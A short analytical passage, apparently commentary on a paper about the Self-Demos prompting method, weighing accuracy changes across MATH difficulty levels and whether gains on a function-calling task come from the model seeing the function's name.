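The benefit of Self-Demos shows no clear trend across difficulty levels. Compared with the seeds alone, Self-Demos raised accuracy by 4.3 points on the easiest MATH problems, lowered it by 0.6 on the second level, and raised it by 1.7, 6.7 and 2.2 on the remaining three. With 1,000 problems spread over five levels, much of this variation could be chance. Difficulty is also different from distance from the seeds, because a hard problem can closely resemble a seed.

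Another of the paper's comparisons suggests that extra computation isn't the whole explanation. When GPT-3.5 drafted an answer to the query before writing its demonstrations, instead of stating which function the query needed, accuracy was only 72.3%. The model still wrote extra text and generated demonstrations, but most of the gain disappeared. The most important rival explanation is therefore that the gain comes from seeing the function's name. Once a generated demonstration contains `ROUTE`, the model can copy the name and take the places from the query. A prompt with only the seeds and the function's name would test this.
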